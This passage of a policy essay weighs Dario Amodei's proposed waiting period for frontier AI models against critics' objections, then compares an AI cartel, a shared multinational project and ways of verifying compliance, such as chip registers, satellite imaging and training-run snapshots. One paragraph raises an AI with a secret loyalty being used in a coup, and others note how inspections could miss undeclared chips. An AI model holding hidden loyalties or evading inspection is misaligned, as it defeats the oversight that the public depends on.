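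If the estimates are roughly right, even the longer wait would gain less than half the year Amodei hoped for. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to an offer to slow to 50 km/h. Häggström (2026) revised the offered speed in his comparison to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

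Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an American slowdown alone could not be enough. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Their underlying disagreement is about how hard superintelligence is to control, which nobody knows.

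Investors didn't seem to expect the measures to hurt Anthropic. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but the shares would be unlikely to have risen if investors had expected the company to fall behind.

### Who would gain from a slower race

A slowdown could spread power more widely by giving courts, legislators and competitors time to catch up with the leading developer. If AI research runs at ten times its old speed, three months of exclusive access allow as much research as two and a half years did before. At twice the old speed, they allow only as much as six months did.

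The effect also depends on whether the law limits how capable an AI can be or how fast it can improve. Suppose one company's AI scores 100 and a competitor's scores 80. If the law forbids anything above 110, both can eventually reach 110 and the lead disappears. If the law lets each company improve by 10% a year, the leader stays 25% ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the first kind of limit because it seems to apply only to models that advance the frontier, so a follower could keep working while the leader waited.

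In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading developer takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. A developer that slows down alone shrinks its lead and therefore makes its own position less safe, unless it spends the time on safety, as Anthropic says it will. A rule that binds every developer avoids this problem but favors the companies that help write it. They will know how to comply, and they can spread the cost over far more customers than a newcomer can.

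In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf mainly argues that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but expects Anthropic to revise the plan whenever it gets in the company's way.

Karpf is especially scathing about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that supervisors have power only because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply for one, he argues, and evaluators earning a similar salary would depend on people who have invested in Anthropic. He expects them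 to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

This objection is strong against evaluators whom a company invites and can dismiss, but weaker against the legal duty Amodei proposed in November, which would require every frontier developer to admit them. A public agency could also choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's and doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits, though AI companies might be expected to want the opposite on both.

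Evaluators could also make a coup harder, whether or not they slow research. Once AI has replaced most of a company's researchers, outsiders with access to the training data would be among the few people left who might notice an AI's secret loyalty.

The power to enforce a slowdown is dangerous because the government could abuse it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments, because the science of measuring these risks is so poor.

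A president could use such a power to hold back a company that criticised the government while approving a loyal competitor. This is easy to imagine because one court found, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Still, an agency that can only refuse permission is safer than a government that runs the leading project, because blocking a model does not let officials use it. The danger would be smaller still if a refusal expired unless a second body renewed it.

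### A cartel or a shared project

Rules for American companies cannot restrain China. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have proposed an "AI cartel", in which the leading AI powers would jointly restrict the most advanced AI instead of racing to build it. Unlike cartels that limit the supply of oil or steel, this one would limit how capable AI becomes and who may have it.

Rivals have behaved this way before. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Vaynman and Andrew Coe argued that the superpowers, though enemies, colluded to keep nuclear weapons from other countries because each had more influence in a world with few nuclear powers. The treaty the superpowers backed in 1968 recognised five nuclear states and committed all other members to forgo nuclear weapons.

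A cartel is attractive because its members need not trust or like each other, so long as each does better inside it than outside. It would also need few members, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading models. But the cartel would have to control the chip supply, and the most important chipmaking machines and factories are in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Members would also be tempted to cheat, because the first to secretly break the agreement would gain the lead the cartel was meant to prevent.

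A successful cartel between the United States and China would reduce the risk of war between them by placing both above everyone else. Almost four-fifths of the world's people live outside the two countries. India refused to sign the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it separated countries allowed to have the bomb from those that were not, and India later built one. The Toda Peace Institute similarly objects that Amodei's coalition of democracies is too narrow for a danger that affects everyone. It wants the United Nations to help run a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

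Others would replace the competing projects with a shared one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop advanced AI, with its members sharing the benefits and forbidding such work everywhere else. This would end the race but create the monopoly that Forethought warns against, and whoever took control of the consortium would have no competitors.

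Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested a less drastic model in 2025. Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave votes in proportion to investment. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but on important questions it needed partners with at least another 12.5%. The United States joined because it kept most of the influence, and its partners joined because they got satellites they could not have built alone. A similar AI project might attract American allies. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system, and China would have no more reason to accept an American majority than the Soviet Union had.

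The AI Futures Project published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which countries coordinate internationally before any of them regulates AI seriously at home. The group has since suggested that starting with domestic regulation may be better. American inspectors could then learn what works on American companies before anyone asks China to admit them. Coordinating internationally first would reassure companies that fear being the only ones to slow down. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed partly because of a similar dispute over which step should come first.

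### What inspectors could check

Any of these agreements would need a way to detect cheating. Counting chips is the obvious start, because few factories make them. Each chip could have a serial number in a shared register, and inspectors could check that a random sample were where their owners said. Tracking chips is hard, though, and restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite American export controls. A register would also miss chips that a government made secretly at home.

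Counting chips becomes less useful as software improves. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years. A fixed limit on compute would allow more capable AI every year, and a limit that kept falling would eventually restrict computers that universities and ordinary companies use.

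Data-centre inspections could begin with satellites. The largest sites need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide, but satellite images give only a rough idea of what is inside. The upper end of Cottier and Bye's range for the compute at Horinger was almost four times the lower end. Inspectors on the ground could count the chips, but they could not see whether those chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

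In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and developers would keep records of how they had trained it. Inspectors would then rerun small parts of the training to check that the records matched the snapshots. They would need to examine only a small random sample of chips. If a country declared 5 million chips and used 1% of them for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. But checking declared chips would not reveal a run on undeclared ones. Both governments would also have to trust the device that takes the snapshots, which could itself be used for spying.

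Evaluators inside a company can see things that counting chips cannot reveal, such as which model the researchers are using and why. Only they could enforce Amodei's waiting period, because an outsider cannot tell when a model finished training or whether somebody used it for research before the period ended. But evaluators can be overwhelmed. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR had to leave most of the reading to AI. Evaluators also see only the company they are in, so they would miss a secret government project elsewhere.

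The access a state needs to inspect a rival for cheating may also teach it how to attack, as Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A Chinese team that could confirm what Anthropic was training would be well placed to steal the model. A team that inspected a data centre's cooling system would learn how to disable it. Under MAIM, each side already plans to sabotage the other, so neither could dismiss this risk.

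A ban on building very large data centres would be the easiest agreement to check, because satellites could spot the construction months before the chips arrived, without anyone going inside. It would not stop companies from improving AI in existing data centres, and both governments are encouraging companies to build more.
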